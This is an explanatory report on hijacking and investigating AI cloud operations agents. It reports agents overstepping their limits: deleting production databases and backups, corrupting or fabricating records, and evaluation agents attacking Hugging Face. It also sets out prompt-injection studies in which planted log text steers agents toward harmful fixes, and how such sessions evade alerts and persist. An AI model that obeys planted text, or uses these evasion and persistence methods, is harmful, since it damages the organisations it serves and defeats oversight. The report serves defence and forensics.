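Cyera used a series of Claude Opus 4.7 prompts to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. It doesn't give the prompts, a full list of the cases or how often a reviewer overruled the model, so nobody outside Cyera can repeat the count.

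Some of the underlying material is also doubtful, including AI-generated summaries from the incident tracking of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. In Crane's account, he had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although Amazon says the role's permissions allowed them.

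Cyera's text has similar problems. A longer version by Halamish and Tokarev, published a month after Railway reported a full recovery, says PocketOS permanently lost some recent data. Both versions give the Financial Times account of Kiro but omit Amazon's reply.

The totals don't add up either. The study sorts its cases into access-control failures (59), exposed data and secrets (22) and real-world damage (137), which makes 218 rather than 188 or 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the study doesn't say so. The breakdown of the 137 also differs between the text and the chart:

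| Type of real-world damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Deletion is the largest group in both columns, so that finding probably holds despite the errors. The total is weaker evidence about cloud administration, because the study's examples include stalled robotaxis, a trading agent that lost money and someone's erased Windows drive.

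Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies giving agents more freedom to act. Wider use and more press attention could also explain the rise, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many agents were running. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources favour public and dramatic incidents. Cyera also has a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of data-security controls the study recommends.

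The cases most relevant to attribution are those of hidden corruption, where an agent fabricated records or undid somebody's work and the damage wasn't immediately visible. If Dana's agent had put the wrong tax rate on 400 orders and the shop noticed three months later, she might not remember the request, and the shop would have to find the change before it could explain it. Halamish and Tokarev say such damage stays hidden mainly because organisations don't record what an agent did and on whose behalf. That's plausible, but they don't report how many of the 188 organisations had trouble identifying the requester.

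## How an operations agent's session is hijacked

In a hijacked session, someone with no right to direct the agent is directing it, unlike in the losses described so far, where each agent was working for the person who had started it. The session still uses a genuine credential, so the cloud provider authenticates and authorises its calls as usual. Attackers have four main ways to hijack a session, and each starts from control of something different.

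| Route | What the attacker controls | What the agent or platform wrongly trusts | Credential used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in a log, alert, ticket or resource tag | The text, as guidance on what to do | The agent's service account, or that of a person who lent the agent theirs |
| Fault in the agent platform | A login, perhaps one from another organisation | The login, without checking what it should give access to | The agent's service account, if the fault allows control |
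| Stolen token | A copy of a token or key | Possession of the token, as proof of identity | The stolen one |
| Altered software | Code inside the agent or one of its tools | The release, as the publisher's own work | Any that the software can reach |

### Text from strangers in logs and tickets

Prompt injection is text placed in data an AI system reads and worded so that the system treats it as an instruction. A language model receives the engineer's request and the data it looks up as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two.

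Operations agents can't avoid reading text written by strangers, because error logs often repeat the input that caused the error. If someone types a sentence into the username box on the website of Dana's shop, the application may log that no such user exists and quote the whole sentence. That person doesn't need an account with AWS or even with the shop. Tickets and alerts can also contain outsiders' words. Planting text in a resource tag, a label attached to a server or database, usually takes an insider, such as an employee who is allowed to edit tags but not databases. Either attacker would be using the agent as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

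*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on operations agents. "AIOps" is the industry's name for AI in IT operations. In the USENIX Security 2026 version, the attacker has no login and knows only what the target's public pages reveal. The attacker's tool sends faulty requests to those pages so that the application logs errors containing the attacker's text.

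The same errors can start the agent. In the main experiment, an alarm went off when an application produced more than 100 web errors in a minute, and the agent began to investigate. A stranger could therefore both plant the text and start the session, in which case no employee made the request.

The planted text offered a plausible cause for the errors and a matching fix, without telling the agent to abandon its task. An agent looking for a cause and a fix tended to accept both. Pasquini and colleagues tried three harmful fixes: installing software from a source the attacker controls, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They tested each fix on three demonstration applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site), with two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times,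 for 180 trials.

The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. It worked less often against the newer model (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). Of the three applications, the hotel site had the lowest rate, 82%, because an outsider could write only to its records of web addresses, and encoding those addresses garbled the text. In a further test without an alarm, the most resistant agent checked the system on a schedule, and the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs.

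An attack counted as a success if another language model judged that the fix the agent proposed or executed matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of the runs by hand and found no mistakes in that judgement. The share of companies that would lose a server could be lower than the 90% success rate, since many would require someone to approve the fix first. But the approver might not catch a false diagnosis, because the agents often added correct details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, which would make the diagnosis look well researched.

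Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injections, which tell a model to ignore its instructions, in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. All ten failed, and the agent recognised an attack in just over half of the runs. A company that tests its agent only with these injections would probably conclude that it was safe.

### Tests with models from 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reports a similar test, run in April 2026 on eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Shah planted 32 attack texts in realistic AWS logs, error reports and build records, added 10 harmless texts for comparison, and ran each text five times per model. The agents could issue any command, but the test program intercepted every command instead of running it.

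The table shows the results when the instructions described the agent as able to investigate and fix problems. A command counts as "dangerous" if it matched a list of risky patterns, such as changing permissions.

| Model | Issued the attacker's exact command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
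| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet never issued the attacker's command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in about a fifth of the attack runs and in none of the harmless ones (last column), so the planted text seems to have influenced it. Claude Opus issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless text as after an attack, so its overall figure is weak evidence of the attack's effect, although it did issue the attacker's exact command in 8.8% of attack runs. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless runs, which is worrying even without an attacker. Some of the harmless texts were reports of incidents that somebody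 had already resolved, which Shah included to see whether a model would repeat the old repair.

A model could also spot an attack without fully resisting it. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of runs. Gemini once recognised a text as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part of the command, and issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

Telling the agent to report its findings and not carry out fixes worked well for seven of the eight models, which then issued the attacker's command in less than 2% of runs, but Llama still did so in 30%. Removing the agent's permission to make changes doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, but it also leaves the agent unable to repair anything.

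Cloud providers sell filters that scan text for prompt injection, and these did badly in both studies. Shah found that Azure's filter caught one of the 32 attack texts and Google Cloud's caught none, while AWS's doesn't inspect the results an agent gets from its tools. The filters caught the same texts when Shah presented them outside a log. In the earlier study, Azure's filter and one from Meta missed every attack, and the best of the three, a research system called DataSentinel, caught 15%.

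Shah wrote all of LogJack's attack texts alone, tested no commercial operations agent, and let the agents attempt any command. AWS DevOps Agent, by contrast, allows only changes on a supported list. The percentages are probably too high for a well-restricted product. However, the texts were fixed in advance, and a real attacker could revise one that failed and try again.

An agent can also do damage with a bad summary, because the summary may be all that an approver reads. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini as an assistant to security analysts, with no tools. Direct orders to ignore its instructions never made it classify an attack as harmless, but false claims of authority did so for 68% of the malicious log entries. Text that imitated the structure of the log spoiled 96% of summaries, usually by making the model leave out the attack or play it down.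 Across all tasks and types of text, the strongest defence reduced the average success rate of these manipulations from 27% to 12%. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so the percentages may not carry over to a current operations agent.

### Replacing strangers' text before the agent reads it

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from the logs the agent reads, without trying to detect whether the text is malicious.

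Before deployment, the defender sends requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application, then searches the logs, metrics and traces for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model then drafts a template for each type of entry, showing where the outsider's text begins and ends. The researchers recommend that a person check these templates. When the agent asks for logs, the software replaces the text in those fields with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Human investigators keep the original log.

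The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. The defence also had little effect on the agent's ordinary work. On 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, run three times each, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. However, the test was small and covered two applications, and because the agent failed half its runs even without the defence, the test could have missed a moderate loss of ability.

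The method depends on finding every field an outsider can write to, and on log entries being regular enough to fit a template. It doesn't protect against someone who can alter the agent's tools. It would also be hard to apply to support tickets, which consist mostly of the customer's own words, so an agent that saw only labels would have nothing to investigate.

### AWS's safeguards and its customers' duties

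In its June 2026 documentation for DevOps Agent, AWS listed four safeguards against prompt injection. The first was a restriction on the agent changing resources, which AWS relaxed in August. The agent could also act only within the roles the customer had assigned. The underlying models had classifiers meant to detect injection, and the agent couldn't edit its journal to hide what it had done.

AWS also requires customers to let only trusted users access any outside system that supplies the agent with data, and to ensure that connected sources contain trusted data unlikely to be used in an attack. Customers are responsible for any tools they add, which AWS recommends keeping read-only.

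The duty concerning trusted data is almost impossible for a public website to meet. The shop's logs contain whatever visitors type, and the shop can't limit its website to visitors it trusts. It could filter the logs as AIOpsShield does, but AWS doesn't list filtering among the customer's duties. In effect, AWS leaves the customer responsible for the text that gives attackers an easy way to reach operations agents.

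The restriction on changes was the strongest safeguard, but it no longer protects customers who have turned on directed actions. These customers rely on approval and the session policy instead, but the policy can't stop planted text from shaping the diagnosis that leads someone to approve a change. AWS gives no detection rate for the classifiers, and Shah's tests didn't cover them. The protected journal helps people investigate a hijacking afterward but doesn't prevent one.

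Approval steps can also have gaps. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) covers injection vulnerabilities that an independent researcher demonstrated in two of the company's coding assistants. If an assistant read a malicious file while the user had a chat open, it could run certain commands without asking the user to confirm them. Some of the attack text used invisible characters, so a person reading the file might not have noticed it.

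### Two faults in Azure SRE Agent

An attacker who finds a fault in the agent's platform doesn't have to mislead the model. Microsoft disclosed two serious faults in Azure SRE Agent in 2026, one that exposed sessions to eavesdroppers and one that let users gain permissions.

The eavesdropping fault is CVE-2026-32173 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) credits Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at Enclave AI, with finding it. His blog post described watching an agent as it worked. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a record Microsoft supplied on 2 April, places the fault in the SignalR hub of the agent's gateway. SignalR is Microsoft's technology for sending live updates to a user's screen.

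Each organisation that uses Microsoft's sign-in service has its own directory, called a tenant. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903* (2026) explains that the gateway checked whether a caller's token was valid, but not whether the caller had any right to the tenant they were connecting to. Someone with an account at another organisation could therefore watch a company's session live, including the chat, the model's reasoning, its commands and any credentials that appeared.

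The fault let an attacker eavesdrop on the agent but not give it orders. Microsoft's record rates the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity and availability as none. An eavesdropper could perhaps still have used a credential seen in the stream.

Microsoft lists the fault as "Not Exploited", and on 3 April CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation. These records are good evidence that nobody had reported an attack, but weaker evidence against eavesdropping. CISA made its entry a day after publication, and Positive Technologies describes the eavesdropping as silent, so victims may have had no way to notice it. Microsoft hosts the service, so it could fix the fault without customers installing anything.

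Microsoft's catalogue record gives the fault a score of 8.6 out of 10, while another listing of Microsoft's data gives 7.5. The scores differ because only the higher one counts the harm as spreading beyond the faulty component. It surely does spread if a stranger can read credentials for somebody else's cloud, so 8.6 seems more sensible.

The August fault, CVE-2026-62830, could have done more damage than the one in April, but much less information about it is public. Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record of 6 August, which gives a score of 9.9 and describes a missing authorisation check that let "an authorized attacker" gain privileges over a network. Such an attacker already has some legitimate access, and the score is based on a low level of access being enough. The score is also based on a high impact on confidentiality,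 integrity and availability, so this fault, unlike the one in April, could apparently have let an attacker make changes.

National agencies repeated the warning but added little. *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), from Spain's INCIBE, rates the fault critical, and *Advisory NCSC-2026-0287* (2026), from the Dutch NCSC-NL, lists its impact as obtaining elevated rights. None of these records explains what access the attacker started with or ended up with. Someone with the product's Reader role might be able to do what only an Administrator should, such as approve an action, but this is a guess.

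In its record of the August fault, Microsoft doesn't mention any attack that used it. It marks exploit code as "unproven" and notes an official fix. "Unproven" means that no working attack code is known to exist, so somebody could still have found the fault earlier and used it quietly.

### Stolen tokens and keys

A cloud provider generally accepts a token from anyone who presents it, so a thief who copies the agent's token can call the provider from another computer without going through the agent.

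The thief's calls then bypass the agent's own safeguards. Review mode doesn't hold them for approval, the agent's list of refused operations doesn't apply, and the agent journal doesn't record them. Limits attached to the credential still work, because the provider enforces them on every call. If someone stole credentials that AWS had issued for one approved resize, the session policy would allow the thief only that resize, and only until the credentials expired. A stolen static key has no session policy to restrict it.

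Tokens can leak from many places. The PocketOS agent found one in a file unrelated to its task, and a thief with access to the same files could have found it too. The programs that connect agents to their tools can also leak tokens. GCVE's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) describes a fault in one such program, a Microsoft server that gives agents access to Azure. A user with some legitimate access could make the server send requests on their behalf and gain privileges. Faults of this type often expose the server's own token, although it is unclear from the record whether this one did. CISA recorded no exploitation. Customers ran this software themselves, so they had to install the corrected version.

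Developers' computers are a third source. Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, had a fault that let commands hidden in a project's configuration files run when a developer opened the project. According to SC Media, the security company Wiz warned that this could expose active cloud credentials and API keys, and that an attacker might lure developers with a fake coding test or a software package whose name resembled a popular one. Wiz told AWS on 20 April 2026, and AWS released a patch on 12 May.

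SC Media describes the commands as running without the user's consent, whereas AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the user first had to trust the project when prompted. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a developer who clicks to trust a folder has agreed to open it but probably doesn't expect it to run commands immediately.

This attack can work without a person or a model misjudging a log entry. If a developer at the shop had the operations agent's key on a laptop, perhaps to test the agent, opening one malicious project could have been enough to let an attacker steal the key.

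### The altered Amazon Q Developer extension

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code. This was also a case of excess permission, because AWS had given its automated build system a GitHub token with more access than it needed. The attacker used that token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the build system included it in the next release.

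JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that malicious code in the extension started Amazon Q's command-line tool with a prompt asking for commands that would wipe the computer and delete cloud resources. Such a prompt would look to the agent like a request from its user. A filter that scans logs for planted text would not catch this prompt, because it came from the extension itself.

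AWS published the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July without noticing the change, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). Security researchers alerted the company on 23 July, and it replaced the release with a clean one within about a day. Users could therefore install the altered extension for almost a week.

AWS's public account changed over two days. On 23 July, the first version of its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) described an "attempted", potentially unapproved modification and said it hadn't affected any production services or end users. On 25 July, AWS acknowledged in an updated version that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension, but said a syntax error had stopped it from running, so it hadn't changed any services or customer environments.

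That conclusion depends on AWS's own inspection of the code, but it's plausible, and others can check it because AWS identified the exact release. But neither a reviewer nor an automated check stopped the code before publication, and customers escaped harm because the attacker made a programming mistake. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", which suggests that publicity was at least part of the aim.

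If the code had worked, the damage would have depended on each developer's credentials. On a laptop with no cloud login, it could have wiped only the laptop. An operations agent is a more valuable target for the same method because it normally runs with a cloud credential. To hijack a hosted product such as AWS DevOps Agent or Azure SRE Agent this way, the attacker would have to get altered code into the provider's service. If a company builds its own agent, one compromised library or tool server could be enough, and the malicious instruction would run under the agent's administrative account.

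## What a hijacked session can do, and how investigators trace it

The cloud provider checks each call against the permissions on the agent's account, so those permissions limit the damage from a hijacked session, no matter how the attacker took it over. If the platform team at Dana's shop had attached AWS's AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy to `OpsAgentRole` without the session policies that AWS's own product adds, the policy would let an attacker do almost anything, but not change users or roles.

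| What the attacker does | Example | Needs rights over users, roles or permissions? | What remains after the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads secrets | Fetches the payment provider's key from the secret store | No | The attacker's copy of the key |
| Changes network rules | Opens the orders database to an outside address | No | The open connection |
| Creates costly resources | Starts fifty large servers to mine cryptocurrency | No | The servers and their bill |
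| Alters data | Overwrites or deletes files in the backup bucket | No | The damaged or missing files |
| Shares a resource | Edits a bucket's policy so that an outside account can read it | No | The outside account's access |
| Grants access through an account | Creates a new user, or gives an existing one more permissions | Yes | The new user or permissions |

The policy prevents only the last of these, and an attacker may find a way around it. If the secret store holds a key for an account that can edit roles, the attacker can read the key and use that account from another computer.

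The division is similar on Azure. Microsoft says that SRE Agent can run any Azure command its permissions allow, and its examples include creating a role assignment. Azure's standard Contributor role doesn't permit that, so the agent would need a further role to give anyone access. But an attacker who can only change virtual machines may still be able to leave a way back in. *Azure Virtual Machine Configuration Modified*, a detection rule from the security-software company Elastic, describes an attacker writing a program into a machine's `userData` field. The machine runs the program at its next restart, possibly long after the agent's session has ended.

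### Google's finding for a role granted by an agent

Security Command Center, Google Cloud's threat-detection product, can detect when an agent grants someone a powerful role. Google Cloud's *Persistence* page for this finding, "Sensitive Role Granted by AI Agent", includes a sample in which an agent makes a user an administrator of Secret Manager, Google's store for passwords and keys. That user could keep reading secrets after the agent's session ended.

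The detector uses the Admin Activity log. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* says the service behind it scans logs in near-real time and requires the product's Premium tier. The finding lists the agent's identity, the caller's address, the operation, the role and the recipient. Google rates its severity medium or high, depending on how sensitive the role is.

The sample has no field for the requester. The only personal email address in it belongs to the recipient of the role, and a responder in a hurry could mistake that person for whoever instructed the agent. The recipient might be the attacker or a new colleague who needed the access. The fields would contain the same information if an engineer had properly requested the grant and a manager had approved it.

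Google advises the responder to contact the project's owner and look for other changes to permissions. Depending on what the investigation finds, the responder might then delete the agent's service account, replace the project's service account keys, delete the agent, and remove unfamiliar servers, snapshots and accounts. Google warns that these steps might disrupt operations and that anything else using the deleted service account will lose access. The list doesn't explicitly include withdrawing the role that the agent granted. That role now belongs to the recipient and would remain after the agent's account is deleted, so a responder should also withdraw it.

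The agent in Google's sample runs on Google's agent platform. The detector might not distinguish a self-built agent on an ordinary virtual machine from any other service account. Google Cloud's *Persistence* page for anomalous grants describes a more general finding for sensitive permissions granted by any service account, but that finding wouldn't show the responder that an AI agent was involved.

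### Why a hijacked session looks like ordinary work

Granting a powerful role is unusual enough to justify an alert, but most of an operations agent's calls are routine, and an attacker can make the same ones. The severity ratings in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* reflect this problem. The overview rates exporting a live database to a bucket outside the organisation as high severity. It rates fetching a service account token from the machine's local address as low, probably because agents on Google Cloud normally get their credentials that way. It rates an agent's check of its own permissions as low if Google Cloud allows the request and high if it refuses. An attacker who uses only the agent's existing permissions, and stays close to its usual work, would therefore cause few serious alerts.

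Harmful changes to data are even easier to miss. Google Cloud has a detector for database superusers writing to ordinary tables, but it needs pgAudit on PostgreSQL or database auditing on MySQL, and its findings are low severity by default. It covers only the `postgres` account on PostgreSQL and `root` on MySQL, so it wouldn't detect an attacker making the shop's agent change 400 orders through the `ops_agent` login. On Azure, the Activity Log doesn't record which property of a virtual machine changed, so Elastic's rule can't distinguish the `userData` attack from a harmless change. The rule therefore collects these changes for comparison with other evidence instead of raising an alert.

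A sign-in from a new source address can reveal a stolen credential. *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel* (Marcel_Graewer, 2026) recommends flagging an application account that signs in from an address it hasn't used in the previous two weeks. These accounts usually connect from the same few places, so a new address is a clearer warning than it would be for a travelling employee. But Azure doesn't send the necessary sign-in logs to a customer's monitoring system by default. The method also doesn't detect prompt injection, because the agent's own server makes the attacker's calls from its usual address.

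The cloud log may not show whether an attacker caused a harmful call. An agent could open a database to the internet because of text an attacker planted, or because it misjudged how to fix a connection fault. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on the security of an open-source agent, argues that such cases are hard to tell apart afterwards without a record of how the agent reached its decision.

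### Stopping a hijacked session

The quickest way to stop a hijacked AWS role is to attach a policy that denies everything. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that this also stops any legitimate application using the role. If the shop's agent starts 30 tasks an hour and each takes 10 minutes, an average of five are running at any moment. A deny-all policy would interrupt those tasks, perhaps leaving a repair half finished, and would make every later task fail until somebody removed the policy.

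AWS also has a button that revokes a role's active sessions. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, it blocks every session that started before the click or within about 30 seconds after it, while later sessions work normally. Revoking sessions helps if someone has stolen temporary credentials, because the stolen copy stops working and the agent's server can get new ones. It helps much less against planted text, because the agent would start a new session, read the same log and perhaps follow the same instruction again. An attacker using Dana's chat login could also send another message.

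AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that a responder can block one session without disturbing the others by denying access to a particular session name or source identity. The shop's code names every session `ops-agent` and sets no source identity, so a responder can't block one task's session alone, and an investigator can't find who requested the task.

Disabling a static key may not be enough either. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* warns that temporary sessions obtained with a key keep working after the company deactivates it. The company also has to deny permissions to the key's user or wait for the sessions to expire, which can take up to 36 hours for some types of temporary credential. On Azure, an attacker with enough rights could add a new secret to an application account, and Marcel_Graewer notes that this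 access survives password resets and session revocation.

None of these measures reverses what the attacker has already done. The shop would still have to close the database connection, delete the servers, remove the outside account from the bucket's policy and replace any key the attacker might have read. A responder can find these changes by listing everything the role did from the earliest suspicious call onwards, although the list will also include legitimate tasks.

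Google advises deleting the service account, which is drastic when the case might turn out to be a mistake. AWS's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* instead reversibly blocks a suspected user or role and preserves its configuration for the investigation. That seems a better first step when nobody yet knows whether the agent was hijacked.

### Matching a logged call to a task by time

Suppose CloudTrail shows that `OpsAgentRole` opened the orders database to an unfamiliar internet address at 14:20:07. The shop's investigator wants to know which task caused the change. CloudTrail contains no task identifier, so she searches the agent journal for tasks that were running then and finds six.

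That is a typical number for an agent this busy. With 30 tasks an hour lasting 10 minutes each, an average of 30 × 10/60 = 5 other tasks are running at the time of any call. If tasks start at random, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that no other task is running is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. At two tasks an hour, the average is one-third and the probability is e^(−1/3), or about 72%.

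If the investigator knows only when an action happened and randomly picks one of the tasks then running, her chance of being right is (1 − e^−m)/m, where m is the average number of other tasks running at that time.

| Situation | Average number of other candidates | Chance of no other candidate | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks an hour | 5 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 30 an hour, but only one task in ten makes a similar call | 0.5 | 61% | 79% |
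| 2 tasks an hour | 0.33 | 72% | 85% |

These figures assume that tasks start independently at a steady average rate, that the agent has no limit on simultaneous tasks, and that both logs have accurate clocks. Real tasks often cluster, however. During an outage, several alarms and engineers may start the agent within a few minutes, which would make overlap more likely at a time when an investigator needs a clear match.

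As the second row shows, the content of a call can help identify the task that made it. If the journal records each tool call with its time and parameters, the investigator can look for the task that changed this firewall rule at 14:20, which will often leave one candidate. Content helps less when two tasks make similar calls, or when the cloud log omits the new values, as Azure's does for virtual machines.

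She should compare the logged call with the agent's tool calls as well as the engineers' requests. Suppose Ravi had asked the agent to connect a new reporting tool to the orders database, and Dana had asked why checkout was slow. While working on Dana's task, the agent read planted text that led it to change the firewall and open the database. If she compared the change only with the requests, she would trace it to Ravi's conversation, because the attacker's instruction had nothing to do with what Dana asked.

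If no tool call in the journal matches, someone may have stolen the credentials and called AWS directly, though the journal could also be incomplete.

Security teams already match records by time. For each change that a known agent makes in the Azure Activity Log, KQL Search's *Agent*, a query that David Alonso released in June 2026, finds the same agent's closest trace within 15 minutes before or after and reports its conversation ID. The closest trace will often be the right one if the agent logs its tool calls promptly. However, the output doesn't include the time gap or the number of other conversations in the window. At 30 ten-minute tasks an hour, about 20 would be active at some point in that half-hour, so an analyst could easily mistake a guess for an established link.

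A task identifier in both logs would make the guess unnecessary, however many tasks were running.

### Finding the instruction that caused the call

Once the investigator has found Dana's task, she still has to establish whether the firewall change came from Dana, from planted text or from the agent's own poor judgement. She can search Dana's message and everything the agent read before the call for the unfamiliar internet address. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) uses this type of check on saved agent records, searching the genuine user request and earlier outside material for a value used in an action. If the address appears only in an error log that quotes a website visitor, planted text is a likely cause. The match doesn't prove that the text caused the call, because the agent might have copied the address from the log without following any instruction in it.

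An attack can involve several calls, mixed in with calls that serve the original request. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for separating them. The tool starts from a suspicious call and goes back to the closest preceding user request. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which earlier results led to which later calls. It then marks calls whose action, target or limits don't fit the request, and traces them back to the outside material that introduced the attacker's instruction.

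The researchers tested AgentTracer on logs from successful attacks in two existing datasets, mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, it correctly identified where the malicious instruction had entered. This is encouraging, but the researchers constructed the logs, and the method needs complete, unaltered records of requests, reasoning and tool calls. It also wouldn't solve the shop's matching problem. If the journal mixed several engineers' conversations together, the closest preceding request could be Ravi's when the call belonged to Dana's task.

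Some cases may remain unresolved even with good records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, sorts actions into those a user directly requested, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those an investigator can't classify. The study notes that language models can make different choices from the same input, so investigators who reconstruct everything the agent read may still be left with more than one explanation for what it did.

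### When the log names an innocent person

If an agent uses delegated access, the log entry may contain the name of the person whose authority it used, even when an attacker directed the agent. Such an entry can mislead an investigator more than an entry with no name.

In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a post on the blog of the security company Red Canary, Graeber works through a staged example. An agent sends an outsider an email with the subject "Here is your invoice", and the log entry gives the user as Matt. The entry also contains the agent's ID, but someone who read only the user field would conclude that Matt had sent a suspicious invoice. Graeber asks whether Matt signed in and made the request himself.

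The investigator joins the email log to a log of API calls using a token identifier and a request identifier, then uses the token identifier to find the sign-in record. The identifiers match exactly, so he doesn't have to guess from the times which records belong together. The joined records reveal the address the request really came from and show that an agent called Agent001 had obtained a token on Matt's behalf.

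They still don't show what Matt asked the agent to do. He might have requested the email, or he might have asked for an inbox summary and the agent followed an instruction hidden in a message. The sign-in record shows that the token satisfied the multi-factor requirement, but this came from an earlier login, so it isn't evidence that Matt approved the email. Another field in the record reads `notAgentic`. This describes Matt, the person the agent was acting for, though a reader could take it to mean that no agent was involved.

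The same mistake could happen with Azure SRE Agent. If an Administrator lends the agent her permissions for a repair and planted text has shaped that repair, the Activity Log should show her as the caller. The investigator can then ask her about the change, but the log entry doesn't establish that she wanted it. Suspending her account might stop the current task, but the planted text would still be there for the next one.

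A stolen chat login is harder to recognise, because the agent journal would contain the attacker's messages under Dana's name and the conversation could look like a genuine request throughout. The investigator would need the chat product's login records to see whether the messages came from Dana's usual device and location, and should ask Dana whether she wrote them.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

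It is hard to find a detailed public investigation that traces a hijacked operations agent through both a cloud audit log and an agent journal. Companies have little reason to publish such investigations, so some may have taken place without becoming public.

The closest published case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents from an OpenAI evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agents had done, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. The case differs from a hijacked operations agent because the agents weren't using an administrative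 account that Hugging Face had given them, but the records of their actions were similarly separate from the records of their sessions.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect such records while an agent is still active. An investigator places a unique string, such as an invented reference code, in material the agent is likely to read. The company hosting the language model then searches its logs from a narrow period for that string and finds the account behind the agent. The method requires the company's cooperation. It also requires the agent to still be reading new material, so it can't help with a session that ended before anybody noticed it.

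## Carrying the requester's identity into the cloud call

In the earlier examples, an investigator had to match Dana's message to a CloudTrail entry by time because the agent's server never sent her user ID to AWS. Several methods send a name or identifier with the call. How far an investigator can trust that identity depends on who writes it, who checks it and which log records it.

### AWS source identity and the FinOps Agent

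The agent's server left the source identity field blank when it assumed a role for Dana's resize. CloudTrail includes the field's value in its entries for calls the role session makes.

AWS FinOps Agent, an assistant for managing cloud spending that was in preview in June 2026, uses this field. According to AWS's *Monitoring and observability*, all users of the agent's web application share one role, but each session carries the individual user's IAM identifier as its source identity. When the agent looks up costs or searches CloudTrail for a user, it uses its own role, but the calls still carry that user's identifier.

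An administrator can therefore filter CloudTrail by one identifier and find both the user's activity in the web application and the calls the agent made in response. When the user sends a message, CloudTrail logs a `CreateTurn` operation but not the message itself. The conversation and the agent's reasoning stay in the agent journal.

### Dana's resize with the field filled in

The platform team at Dana's shop could do the same for its own agent. Monday's resize would then go like this:

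1. Beforehand, an administrator edits the trust policy of `OpsAgentRole`, which lists who may assume the role, to allow `sts:SetSourceIdentity`. The agent's server needs the same permission in its own policy.
2. When Dana's message arrives, the server calls `AssumeRole` with `dana@shop.example` as the source identity. It also replaces the fixed session name, `ops-agent`, with an identifier for the task.
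3. The server signs the `ModifyDBInstance` call with the temporary credentials, as before.

The shortened CloudTrail entry now looks like this:

```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/OpsAgentRole/task-2c90d4",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": {
        "type": "Role",
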